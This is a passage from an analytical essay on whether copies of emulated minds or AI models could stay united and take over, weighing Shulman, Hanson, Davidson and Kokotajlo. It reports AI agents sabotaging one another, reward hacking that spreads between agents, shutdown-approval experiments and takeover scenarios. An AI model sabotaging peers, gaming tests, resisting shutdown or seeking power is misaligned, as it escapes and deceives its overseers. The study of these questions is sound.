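Their results also support Yudkowsky's claim that time and numbers are different resources. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run gives a researcher more rounds of learning from results, whereas a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. They also made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments, much as a fast emulation might while it waited. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, but the uncertainty is wide enough that there may have been no real gain. None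 of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a truly new component, but neither did the human experts' submissions, so this is weak evidence about whether people are more original.

Models do less well on tests that rely more on judgement. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic's Fable 5 got 60 per cent right, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed studies better than a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

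In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them what to do next. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria. Astra took five minutes per task and Opus took 35, but Astra's greater speed did not help it choose better experiments. Emulations of experienced scientists would do better than today's models because they would have the scientists' judgement, but they would still have to wait for cells to grow.

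## Whether copies of one person would stay united

A million copies of one person would all want the same things when they started, but within a day each would have had different experiences. Most of the takeover scenarios depend on the copies staying loyal to a common plan for months or years. If they don't, the project would be no more united than a very large company.

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) makes the fullest case that copies would stay united. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will accept deletion to serve the group's aims. Few people would accept that today, but Shulman argues that groups whose members did would outcompete everyone else.

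### What a group gains when its members accept deletion

An emulation that kept human hours and worked at its best for three hours a day would spend seven-eighths of its computing time on sleep, leisure and duller work. Its owner could avoid this by saving the mind at its best and starting every short job from that saved state. Shulman expects a severalfold gain for jobs that take less than an hour. The owner would have to delete each copy when its job ended, to free its computers for the next one. Members of a superorganism would accept this, while emulations that cared about their own survival would rather escape. For a longer job, one copy would first study the material, and the group would then save that copy and start others from it to do the work in pieces.

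Training would improve too. The group could teach a skill to thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best copy as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expects most such changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help.

Shulman's national project relied on loyalty tests and regular replacement to keep its copies faithful, and a superorganism would use both. Every copy starts with the motives of its saved state, so the group need only examine that one mind. The group can stage temptations, such as a convincing offer of a bribe. A fresh copy can't learn to recognise these tests because it remembers none of the earlier ones. Because members accept deletion, the group can also replace each copy before experience changes its values.

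Testing would have to be very thorough to protect a secret plan. If a thousand staged temptations produced no betrayal, the true rate could still be as high as three in a thousand. Among a million copies facing similar temptations, that would mean up to 3,000 traitors, and one might be enough to expose the plan. Ruling this out would take millions of tests, which a project could afford only if computing was cheap.

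The last advantage Shulman lists for superorganisms concerns piracy. Suppose a firm spends heavily on training an emulated accountant. Anyone who obtains one copy can make a thousand more, and the temptation to do so would be far greater than with today's software because labour is a much larger part of most firms' costs. The accountant might also want to multiply, which would push her pay down to the subsistence wage and leave nothing to repay the training. Members of a superorganism would refrain from making extra copies, so the group could keep its prices up without relying on patents or courts. It would still need good computer security, since a thief can copy a file without the emulation's consent.

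### Why competition would favour these groups

At subsistence wages, even a small advantage in productivity matters. Suppose the computers for one emulation cost $10,000 a year, and ordinary emulations earn exactly that. One lineage (all the copies descended from one person) accepts deletion and gets 20 per cent more work out of the same machines. Each member earns $12,000, and the lineage spends the extra $2,000 on more computers. It grows by 20 per cent a year while the others stay the same size, and goes from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 25 years. If it gets three times as much work from the machines, this takes a little over four years.

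The ordinary emulations might not last that long. As the lineage expanded, it would bid up the rent on computers, and emulations with no savings couldn't pay the increase.

A government could protect ordinary emulations with regulation or a basic income. Shulman replies that such rules would slow growth, and that a country without them might grow so much faster that others would have to adopt its policies or submit to it. His argument depends on the very fast growth that Hanson predicts and Caplan doubts. If economies grew at today's speed, a country could afford to protect its less productive emulations for a long time.

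### A war that kills nine in ten

Shulman gives a military example in which two powers both have weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population.

If the attackers care about their own survival, each faces a 90 per cent chance of death, and hardly any prize would be worth that. Members of a superorganism care about the group's aims and already expect deletion as part of ordinary work. The retaliation would destroy nine-tenths of the group's running copies, but the group could replace them from saved states as it built new computers. With its rival destroyed, the group would return to its original size in under four months if its population could double every month.

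The example shows that fear of death would no longer prevent war, but other things might. A first strike that completely destroys a country leaves little to capture, and Shulman's attacker needs what it captures to rebuild. A third country could attack while the winner had only a tenth of its strength. A rival could also target whatever the superorganism does care about, such as its stored minds and chip factories. So a superorganism would be harder to deter than a human country, but probably not impossible to deter.

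### Tyranny and treaties

Shulman concludes that loyal copies could serve a ruler as soldiers, officials and police, as in the national project, perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents. These police could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on dangerous weapons, but they could also make a totalitarian government permanent.

More hopefully, copying minds could let countries enforce treaties they can't enforce now. Two states that distrust each other, each run by copies of a different person, might agree to restrict a dangerous technology but refuse to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories, because inspectors can also spy. Shulman suggests joint inspection teams with copies from both sides, working inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Each inspector can raise the alarm independently, but their messages must be short and public, which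 makes it hard to hide a code in them. Afterwards, the two governments restore the inspectors to versions saved before the inspection, so they forget any secrets they saw.

Human inspectors can't do that, and this may be the most useful idea in the paper. But it depends on a program that neither side can secretly alter, and it is hard to be confident that anyone could write one now that AI models have broken into the most secure test network AISI had built.

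Superorganisms could build a singleton from treaties by adding more countries to them. Shulman thinks they would want to, because competition would otherwise force each of them to accept risky changes to its members' minds, until little that people value was left. In his view, superorganisms therefore make a bad world government more likely and endless competition less likely.

### Hanson's reply

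Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He points out that loyalty across larger groups would have been an advantage in both evolution and business, yet it has mostly developed on a small scale. The parts of one brain share values more than the members of a family do, and a firm's staff share them more than a nation's citizens do. He also doubts that shared values help as much as Shulman thinks. For example, two rescuers who both want everyone out of a burning building may still search the same room.

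Shulman's method also has drawbacks. If the group keeps deleting copies and returning to a single master version, it loses what the copies learned, because there may be no easy way to merge their minds. A master that does every job fairly well may be worse at each job than a copy that has specialised in it. Hanson also suspects that a large mind's values aren't stored separately from the rest of it. A copy that spends years as a police officer learns facts about crime but also comes to see people differently. And since evolution has already shaped people to work in loyal teams, he expects that making them more loyal would weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

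Hanson thinks property and contracts could provide most of the economic gains at lower cost. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and stop running when it could no longer pay. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little, without needing to be devoted to a collective. An emulation society would need property law anyway to stop copies of different people from robbing or enslaving each other, and applying it among copies of the same person would cost little more. Hanson grants that all the workers in a trade might be copies of one highly trained person, and that these copies would coordinate a bit better than strangers. He expects this to make organisations somewhat larger, but not to produce anything close to a world state.

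This is a strong reply to the claim that superorganisms would take over the economy. It is weaker against a conspiracy, because no court will enforce a contract to overthrow the government. Shulman had listed political action among the cases where formal legal coordination might be unavailable. A conspiracy would also need only a selected group to stay loyal for perhaps a year or two, which is much easier than keeping a whole civilisation united.

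### How copies grow apart

Replacing copies is harder in a conspiracy than in a call centre. A copy that answers a customer's question can be deleted an hour later, but a copy that has promised a general a ministry has to remember the promise. The group could save that copy's new state and use it from then on, but its values would be slightly different and would need testing again. The leaders would have to remember the most, so their values would have the most time to change.

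High speed makes the problem worse. An emulation that runs for a fortnight at a speed-up of 1,000 lives through 38 years, which is long enough for a young radical to become cautious. A team that used its speed to do decades of work in a month would also age by decades. Constant contact between the copies would help keep their opinions aligned, but they would have to spend time talking.

A more direct objection is that even twins fight, and people who share an ideology split into factions. Russia's Marxists agreed on the need for a revolution, but in 1903 they divided into Bolsheviks and Mensheviks, partly over who should count as a party member. Copies would start with more in common than the Marxists had, since they would also agree about things that party programmes leave out, such as whom to trust and how much risk to take. But if the original person enjoyed being in charge, every copy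 would too, and only one of them could lead.

A commenter on Hanson's post similarly argues that a superorganism needs particular values, not merely shared ones. Copies of a selfish person share a personality, but each cares mainly about itself. If there is only enough computing power to run half of them, they have the same reason to fight as any other selfish people. Copies of someone who cares mainly about a country or a religion want the same outcome regardless of which copies survive.

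### Would a copy agree to be deleted?

Some people might accept deletion without being especially self-sacrificing, because of what they believe about survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is being connected to someone in the future by memories, intentions and character, or by overlapping chains of such connections, rather than being the same person. Someone who believes this might see deletion an hour after copying as the loss of an hour, provided that another copy carries on. They would lose much more if deleted after ten years apart, which is another reason for a superorganism to keep its copies' lives short.

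Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive as a copy. In 2009 the PhilPapers survey asked hundreds of them about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. According to figures quoted by a reader on the website Christ and Pop Culture, 36.2 per cent chose survival, 31.1 per cent chose death and 32.7 per cent gave other answers. Shulman takes this as a sign that many people could hold a broad view of survival, but he notes that the question is only about a person's future self. A copy facing deletion leaves its place to another copy, which shares its past but won't remember its last hours.

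Shulman thinks people who care equally about all their future copies would want those copies to care about one another. If Anna is about to become two copies and wants both to do well, she has a reason to make each care about the other. Other people might think of deletion as death and accept it anyway. Shulman's example is a soldier who is willing to die for her country, and who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects.

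The average person's opinion matters little, because a project chooses whom to scan. Even if only one person in a thousand would go through with it, that leaves eight million candidates. Surveys are poor evidence of what people would do, but the project could ask a test copy and see whether it tried to escape. An owner who controls the computers can also delete copies without asking them. Consent matters most when the copies control their own machines, as they would in Shulman's private takeover.

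An experiment on AI models suggests that a mind's beliefs about itself can change what it will accept. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five models to identify with different things, such as their goals, their preferences, their model family or their weights (the stored numbers that make up a model). The training examples only described what the model was, and included no wishes. They then asked each model whether it would approve its own shutdown and replacement by an identical copy. Without this training, models approved 47 per cent of the time, compared with 74 to 95 per cent for models that identified with something that copies can share. Models that identified with their weights approved only 18 per cent of replacements by an unrelated model, so the training hadn't simply made them agreeable.

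These results support Shulman's suggestion that a group could make its members more willing to accept deletion by teaching them what to regard as themselves. But they are written answers about imaginary shutdowns, and a language model has no evolved fear of death to overcome.

### What twins can tell us

Identical twins are the closest thing we have to copies of a person, and in experiments they cooperate more than other siblings. The psychologist Nancy Segal found this in 1984 with young twins working on joint tasks, as she recalls in *Twins Reared Together and Apart* (Segal, 2017). In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each twin chose whether to cooperate with the other or betray them. The identical twins cooperated more often and for longer.

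Identical twins are also good at coordinating without discussion. In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, children aged 7 to 13 answered questions, in some cases while trying to match their partner's answers. The 53 identical pairs agreed significantly more often than the 85 fraternal pairs or the 42 pairs of unrelated children of the same age who had grown up together. Copies of one person could probably coordinate even better, which would help them carry out a plot if they lost contact with one another.

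Identical twins seem less harmonious at home. Mark, Pike and colleagues (2016), in *Using Twins to Better Understand Sibling Relationships*, asked the parents of 234 pairs of young twins and 173 pairs of ordinary siblings how the children got on. On average, identical twins had no better relationships than fraternal twins or other siblings. Children who can guess each other's answers may still quarrel.

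The story of Jack and Oskar, which Segal also tells, is a better warning for anyone who plans to copy a loyal follower. They were identical twins, born in Trinidad in 1933, and their parents separated when the boys were six months old. Jack stayed with his Jewish father and became strongly pro-British. Oskar went to Nazi Germany with his mother, joined the Hitler Youth and became strongly pro-German. They met at 20, disliked each other's politics and parted with no plan to meet again. Researchers later found that their personalities and abilities were similar, and each man realised that he would have held the other's opinions if they had swapped places.

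Copies of an adult would be much more alike than Jack and Oskar, because they would share a childhood, a language and their existing convictions. Scores on personality tests correlate at about 0.5 between identical twins, whether or not they grew up together, while two new copies would match perfectly. Copies would therefore probably cooperate better in their first weeks than twins do. Twins are a better guide to what might happen after copies have spent decades apart, which a fast emulation could live through in a month.

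### Cooperation between copies of an AI model

AI models allow a more direct test, since researchers can run identical copies and watch what they do. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had three copies of one model translate the same software, each into a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them and began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts and running programs that shut down the others' work.

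These fights ended in a truce in 98 per cent of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, but with two older models, most runs ended by force or never settled. Having the same mind didn't prevent conflict when the copies had different instructions. Two departments of an emulation project could easily get into a similar fight if their managers gave them incompatible targets.

Copies may also cooperate without caring about each other. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models how similar the other player in a prisoner's dilemma was to them. Six of the nine always betrayed a player described as 0 per cent similar and always cooperated with one described as 100 per cent similar. Their reasoning was mostly selfish. A player who expects the other to make the same choice only has to compare mutual cooperation with mutual betrayal, and cooperation leaves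 that player better off.

Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. If the players are similar enough to make the same choice with probability q, cooperating yields 3q on average and betraying yields q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The six models switched to full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent similarity.

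This kind of unity weakens as copies grow apart and become harder to predict. It also depends on how the original person reasons. One model, GPT 5.4 mini, betrayed the other player at every level of similarity, often because it reasoned as if it couldn't affect the other player's choice. Copies of a person who thought that way would betray each other too. Kundu and colleagues also found that cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players.

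Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four copies of a model decide how many of their ten points to put into a shared pot each round. Telling the copies that they were playing against themselves changed their behaviour, but in no consistent direction. Among copies instructed to play selfishly, being told this made those of Qwen3 contribute up to 2.5 points more and those of Llama 4 contribute less.

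Even when copies cooperate, they may only be following a habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six copies of a model 40 units each and ten rounds to pay into a shared pool. If the pool fell short of 120, everyone risked losing what they had left. Four of the five models tested paid roughly an equal share however large the risk, and four of the five still paid when there was no risk and paying was pointless. Success in this game is therefore poor evidence that the copies share an aim or would stay united if circumstances changed.

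Habits like these seem to come largely from training. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models' cooperation and trust varied more with the company that built them than with their size or generation. For emulations, the original person's upbringing and character would take the place of training, so who is scanned would probably matter more than how many copies are made.

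### Shared faults

Copies can also go wrong together without a common goal. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads between AI agents, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six main models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. An honest agent could fail the test or report it. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required, although its instructions forbade this.

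In most of the experiments, every agent ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents in a team could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. The results below come from several of the experiments with that model.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7 per cent |
| A record with only honest work | 4 per cent |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94 per cent |
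| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68 per cent |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34 per cent |

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent. Other models were less easily influenced, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

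Each agent had the same weakness, a readiness to treat an accepted cheat as permission or as a useful method, and met the same temptation. The agents weren't conspiring, and one agent's cheating didn't help the others. So the experiments are evidence that copies share faults, but very little evidence about whether they would share aims. Anderson similarly concludes from real cases, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, that when one instance of a model starts to misbehave in some situation, others are likely to follow.

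One of Vaid's results supports Shulman's idea of replacing copies before they change. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70 per cent of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so most of the effect had disappeared. Replacing copies would remove a disloyal habit in much the same way, but the new copies would keep any weakness already in the saved state. A rival who found an argument that turned one copy against the plan could try it on all the others.

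## How long the first team would stay ahead

Even a perfectly united team of copies would gain little from its unity if a rival team were just as large and fast. The two would compete for customers, allies and computers, much as Hanson expects. A team with no such rival might be able to take control, so the risk depends heavily on how long the first team goes without one. Hanson guessed that its nearest rival would be about a year behind.

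With a year's lead, a team running at a speed-up of 1,000 could do a thousand years of thinking before its rival started. By the rough estimates given earlier, that year would produce as much as centuries of ordinary work on proofs, but less than two years of ordinary laboratory work, because most time in a laboratory is spent waiting.

### How a small lead can grow

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country ahead in AI could gain a decisive lead through economic growth alone. The essay is about AGI, but the argument would also apply to emulations and any other workers that an owner can produce quickly by spending money.

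When two countries both grow by 3 per cent a year, the one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. Davidson expects this to change once a country can turn its output directly into more workers, who then produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

A simple version of his model is

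dY/dt = aY²,

where Y is a country's output and a is a constant. The growth rate is aY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. An economy that starts at Y₀ reaches

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − aY₀t).

Suppose one economy starts at 1 and another at 0.5, and they neither trade nor copy each other's technology. The years in the table assume the larger one starts out growing at 3 per cent a year.

| at | Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
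|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 33 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 |

After 30 years, the larger economy is growing at 30 per cent a year and the smaller one at 2.7 per cent. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output soon after year 33, just as the research model gave infinite knowledge when β was above 1.

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, always 33 years behind. As growth speeds up, the same lag produces a larger ratio between their sizes. Davidson gives a similar example. A country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rates. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times the size of the other's.

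### Trade and imitation

Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, the rest of the world would be the larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world on its own.

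He thinks the leader in AI might come to produce more than half of the world's output. Britain's share rose from 1 per cent to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900, and a similar eightfold gain on everyone else would give the United States about 70 per cent. The comparison is generous, because Britain took four centuries and never came close to half. An alliance could pass half more easily, since the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce about that much.

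But no country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. If the leader's economy was doubling every year, the leader would make up the loss in less than two years, and it could avoid most of the damage by withdrawing from trade gradually.

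Davidson takes imitation more seriously. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, which is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. The leader's own companies would also want to sell abroad. American AI might teach German workers to build robots, and both the robots and the factories making more of them would then be in Germany. The US government could ban such sales, but American companies would lose a lot of money.

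Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A group of allies might make that effort to leave authoritarian countries behind. A small group that had seized power in the leading country and ran its government with obedient AI might also make it. The second case is close to Shulman's national project, and loyal copies could more easily refuse profitable sales than a country full of competing firms could.

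Allies might also hesitate because they could be cut off next. If 51 people out of 100 cut off and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology, or a government able to stop anyone from breaking away, could prevent this. Copies of a selfish person would have good reason to worry about being cut off, but copies devoted to one cause would have little.

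### Space, and a company on its own

A country could also use a temporary lead to claim unclaimed resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that briefly had 90 per cent of world output might claim 90 per cent of the solar system's energy and keep it after everyone else had copied its technology. Davidson isn't sure that a country with 60 per cent of output could claim more than 60 per cent of the energy, since other countries would see the danger and object. Space would therefore be more useful for making a large lead permanent than for creating one, and the country would have to stay ahead long enough to build an industry there.

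In an appendix, Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, a case closer to that of Shulman's private team. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might gain one by being the first to automate its own research, and then protect its lead by buying most of the world's chips, lobbying for favourable laws or sabotaging its rivals.

The company would then need more factories, machines and buildings than everyone else put together. The world has about $400 trillion worth, far too much to buy, so the company would have to build machines that build more machines. Starting with $1 trillion worth, it would have $512 trillion after nine doublings. That would take nine months if the machines doubled every month. Forethought expects them to double roughly every year soon after AGI, which would make it nine years. Shulman's factories, which double in less than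 a week, would need about two months.

Davidson considered this outcome unlikely but surprisingly plausible. He later raised his estimate because the company would have much better AI by the time it started building on a large scale, but he would still bet against the outcome. The company would also need governments not to intervene while it acquired more industry than any of them had.

### Whether imitators could keep up

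In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that one project could take over even if progress is gradual and many groups share in it. He assumes the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Military technology changed so quickly in the industrial era that a great power thirty years ahead of all the others could probably have conquered them. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a project would need a lead of only 0.3 to 3 years.

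Kokotajlo doesn't expect leaks to speed up in the same way, because spies and talkative employees would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive lead in such a future at 30 per cent or more.

Kokotajlo also denies that the leader would have to invent more than the rest of the world combined, since it could use everything that others published while hiding its own discoveries. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 useful ideas a year, while the leader hides 50 of its own and the runner-up hides 40. After five years the leader knows 5,250 new ideas, the runner-up 5,200 and everyone else 5,000. The leader's advantage over the runner-up is only about 1 per cent. For a larger advantage, it would need the hidden ideas to speed up its research, as Kokotajlo expects,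 or one of them to be exceptionally powerful.

Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but they failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo answers that a whole economy leaks far more than one project does. This seems right for a project that hides its work, but a project that sells to the whole world would leak in many of the same ways as an economy.

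In the comments on Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo went further, arguing that even a small country such as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world if it had a six-month lead during an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Foreign engineers who took apart its products would need months to understand them, and by then the products would be obsolete. Spies would have nobody to recruit, because no human employee would know the important secrets any more.

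Davidson replied that other countries would have AI too, so copying should speed up as much as inventing, and copiers have the advantage of starting with clues. Kokotajlo thought AI that was six months out of date would be far too weak to help. Davidson then estimated that the leader's advantage might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much cleverer and thinking four times as fast, and granted that imitators might be too slow. But he expected software progress to run out eventually, and the others would then get AI about as good as the leader's, perhaps with years of industrial growth still to come. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how fast factories could multiply.

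Kokotajlo also noticed a problem with his own example. He thought that if Israel had 5 per cent of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, the Americans would catch up quickly. The problem would be at least as serious for emulations, because a small team with a better method might still run fewer copies than a large country with a worse one.

A foreign-policy researcher objected that even a huge economy might not bring control. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either country because both have nuclear weapons. The leader would have to disable those weapons, as Shulman's national project would.

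### Whether any invention could jump far enough

Grace made a more general argument against a takeover by AI after attending a conference on the subject. To become more powerful than everyone else, a group needs either one large jump or slightly faster growth for a long time. Nobody grows faster for that long by luck, so the group would need a lasting advantage that nobody else could match, which amounts to a large jump. No human invention has given one group a jump big enough to leave everyone else behind permanently.

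Like Hanson, Grace thinks shared information stops human groups from getting far ahead of one another. Secrecy also slows down the group that practises it. Someone who invented writing and told nobody would have nothing to read but their own notes. Software likewise improves because many people use it and find its faults.

A million copies would themselves be a large group of users, so they would lose less by keeping their work secret than a lone inventor would. They would still miss things that people unlike them would notice.

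Grace also argues that AI could improve hugely on what exists now without doing so in a single step. If developers approach human-level AI gradually, several of them will be close behind the first. This argument is less reassuring about emulation. Half an emulated brain can't do half of an engineer's job, so the commercial value could appear suddenly even if the science had advanced steadily for decades. Rivals might still be only a few months from finishing their own models, but a leader with plenty of spare hardware could run a large workforce during those months. Grace accepts that a lead of a few days would be enough for an AI that became as productive as the rest of the world in that time, but reports having seen no good evidence that this is likely.

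### What rivals could do

Human engineers will build the first emulation, and rivals can hire them. Once the copies take over the research, the engineers will stop learning the latest secrets, but they will still remember how to make the first working model. A rival that hired a few of them could probably build a similar model, though not the cheaper versions the copies designed later.

Other countries could also refuse to sell the leader chips, the machines that make them or the materials that go into them. An embargo would do the most damage while the copies still depended on other people's factories. Kokotajlo doubts that a coalition could pool its research as easily as it could restrict trade, because he thinks AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. If the researchers were emulations, coalition members who trusted one another enough could exchange copies of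 them.

Governments might also threaten force. Some writers on security expect states to sabotage any AI project that seems about to give a rival control of the world, starting with cyberattacks and bombing its data centres if necessary. Very fast emulations would be unusually vulnerable because, at a thousandfold speed-up, a single mind has to fit inside one data centre, so one strike could stop it. The team could keep saved copies of the mind elsewhere, but would need spare computers to restart them. Rivals could not make or carry out such threats if they didn't know the project existed.

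### How close AI developers are in 2026

AI developers already compete to build minds that they can copy, so the gaps between developers give some idea of how long a lead might last. The easiest gap to measure is between the best models that companies sell and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a proprietary model first matched the best open model's current score. The research group Epoch AI collects its own similar comparisons in *Open-weight models*, and AISI has compared the models' hacking skills.

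| Open-weight models compared | How far behind |
|---|---|
| Best model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking, summer 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

Gaps this short support Hanson and Grace, especially as anyone with enough chips can run an open model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that these models are much cheaper to run than older closed systems with similar hacking skills. But the gap may be wider than public tests suggest. An earlier comparison found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. CAISI, an American government testing body, judged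 the open model GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

The leading companies are even closer to one another. On Epoch AI's list of record scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the record from OpenAI in November 2025 and lost it 23 days later. OpenAI then held it for six months before Anthropic took it by less than a point. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Anthropic's Fable 5.1, just behind the leaders.

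The next month, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174, a new record according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous best was 169, and a five-point gain takes about four months at the usual rate of progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new score about a week later.

Overall scores also don't show which skills each model is better at. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found OpenAI's model ahead in math and Anthropic's ahead in software engineering. A rival with a lower overall score might therefore be ahead in the skill most needed for a takeover.

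These leads are in test scores, however, and no model can yet replace a whole employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. A faithful emulation of a good employee would meet that standard on the first day, so a lead of a few months in emulation might matter much more than the same lead in AI does now.

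Falling prices help both leaders and followers. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a follower three months behind would pay about half of what the leader first paid for the same performance. But the leader's costs fall too, and a project that could run 13 times as many copies on the same chips after a year would have made substantial progress toward Shulman's feedback loop.

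### Why the real leads may be longer

The gaps in the table start from the day a company puts a model on sale, which may be long after the company began using it. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture from 2008. A developer's real lead over the open models could therefore be longer than three months, though nobody outside the company knows by how much. A team planning to seize power would have even more reason to keep its best minds to itself.

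A leading team can also make itself harder to imitate. *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* criticises Anthropic for preventing Claude Fable 5 from using its latest capabilities to help AI researchers. At first the company weakened the model's answers without telling the researchers. OpenAI still overtook Anthropic within months, so the restriction gave it little lasting protection.

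Restricting chips may work better. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers). An embargo can therefore protect a leader if it and its allies control the supply of chips.

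Distillation would also help a rival much less with emulations than with AI models. It can transfer many of a model's skills, but an emulated engineer's reports would not contain enough information to rebuild her brain. A rival would need to steal the file or make its own emulation. That would slow down honest competitors, but a rival that stole the file would catch up at once.

Kokotajlo's argument about human-speed copying also holds up in the comparison with AI. Since 2024, the best open models have mostly been two to six months behind the leading models. If they stayed three months behind while progress became ten times faster, the gap would equal two and a half years of progress at today's rate. Today's short leads are therefore good evidence against a takeover at roughly the present rate of progress, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if progress suddenly accelerated.

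Even if no team got far ahead, the teams might be made up of copies of very few people. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Rodriguez quotes Kokotajlo's estimate that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of one to three models, about ten minds would make almost all the decisions. Similarly, if five emulation firms each copied their two best engineers, almost all the decisions would be made by copies of ten people. The firms might stop one another from taking over, but everyone else would still have to live with the judgement and prejudices of those ten people.

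## How copies could be turned into political power

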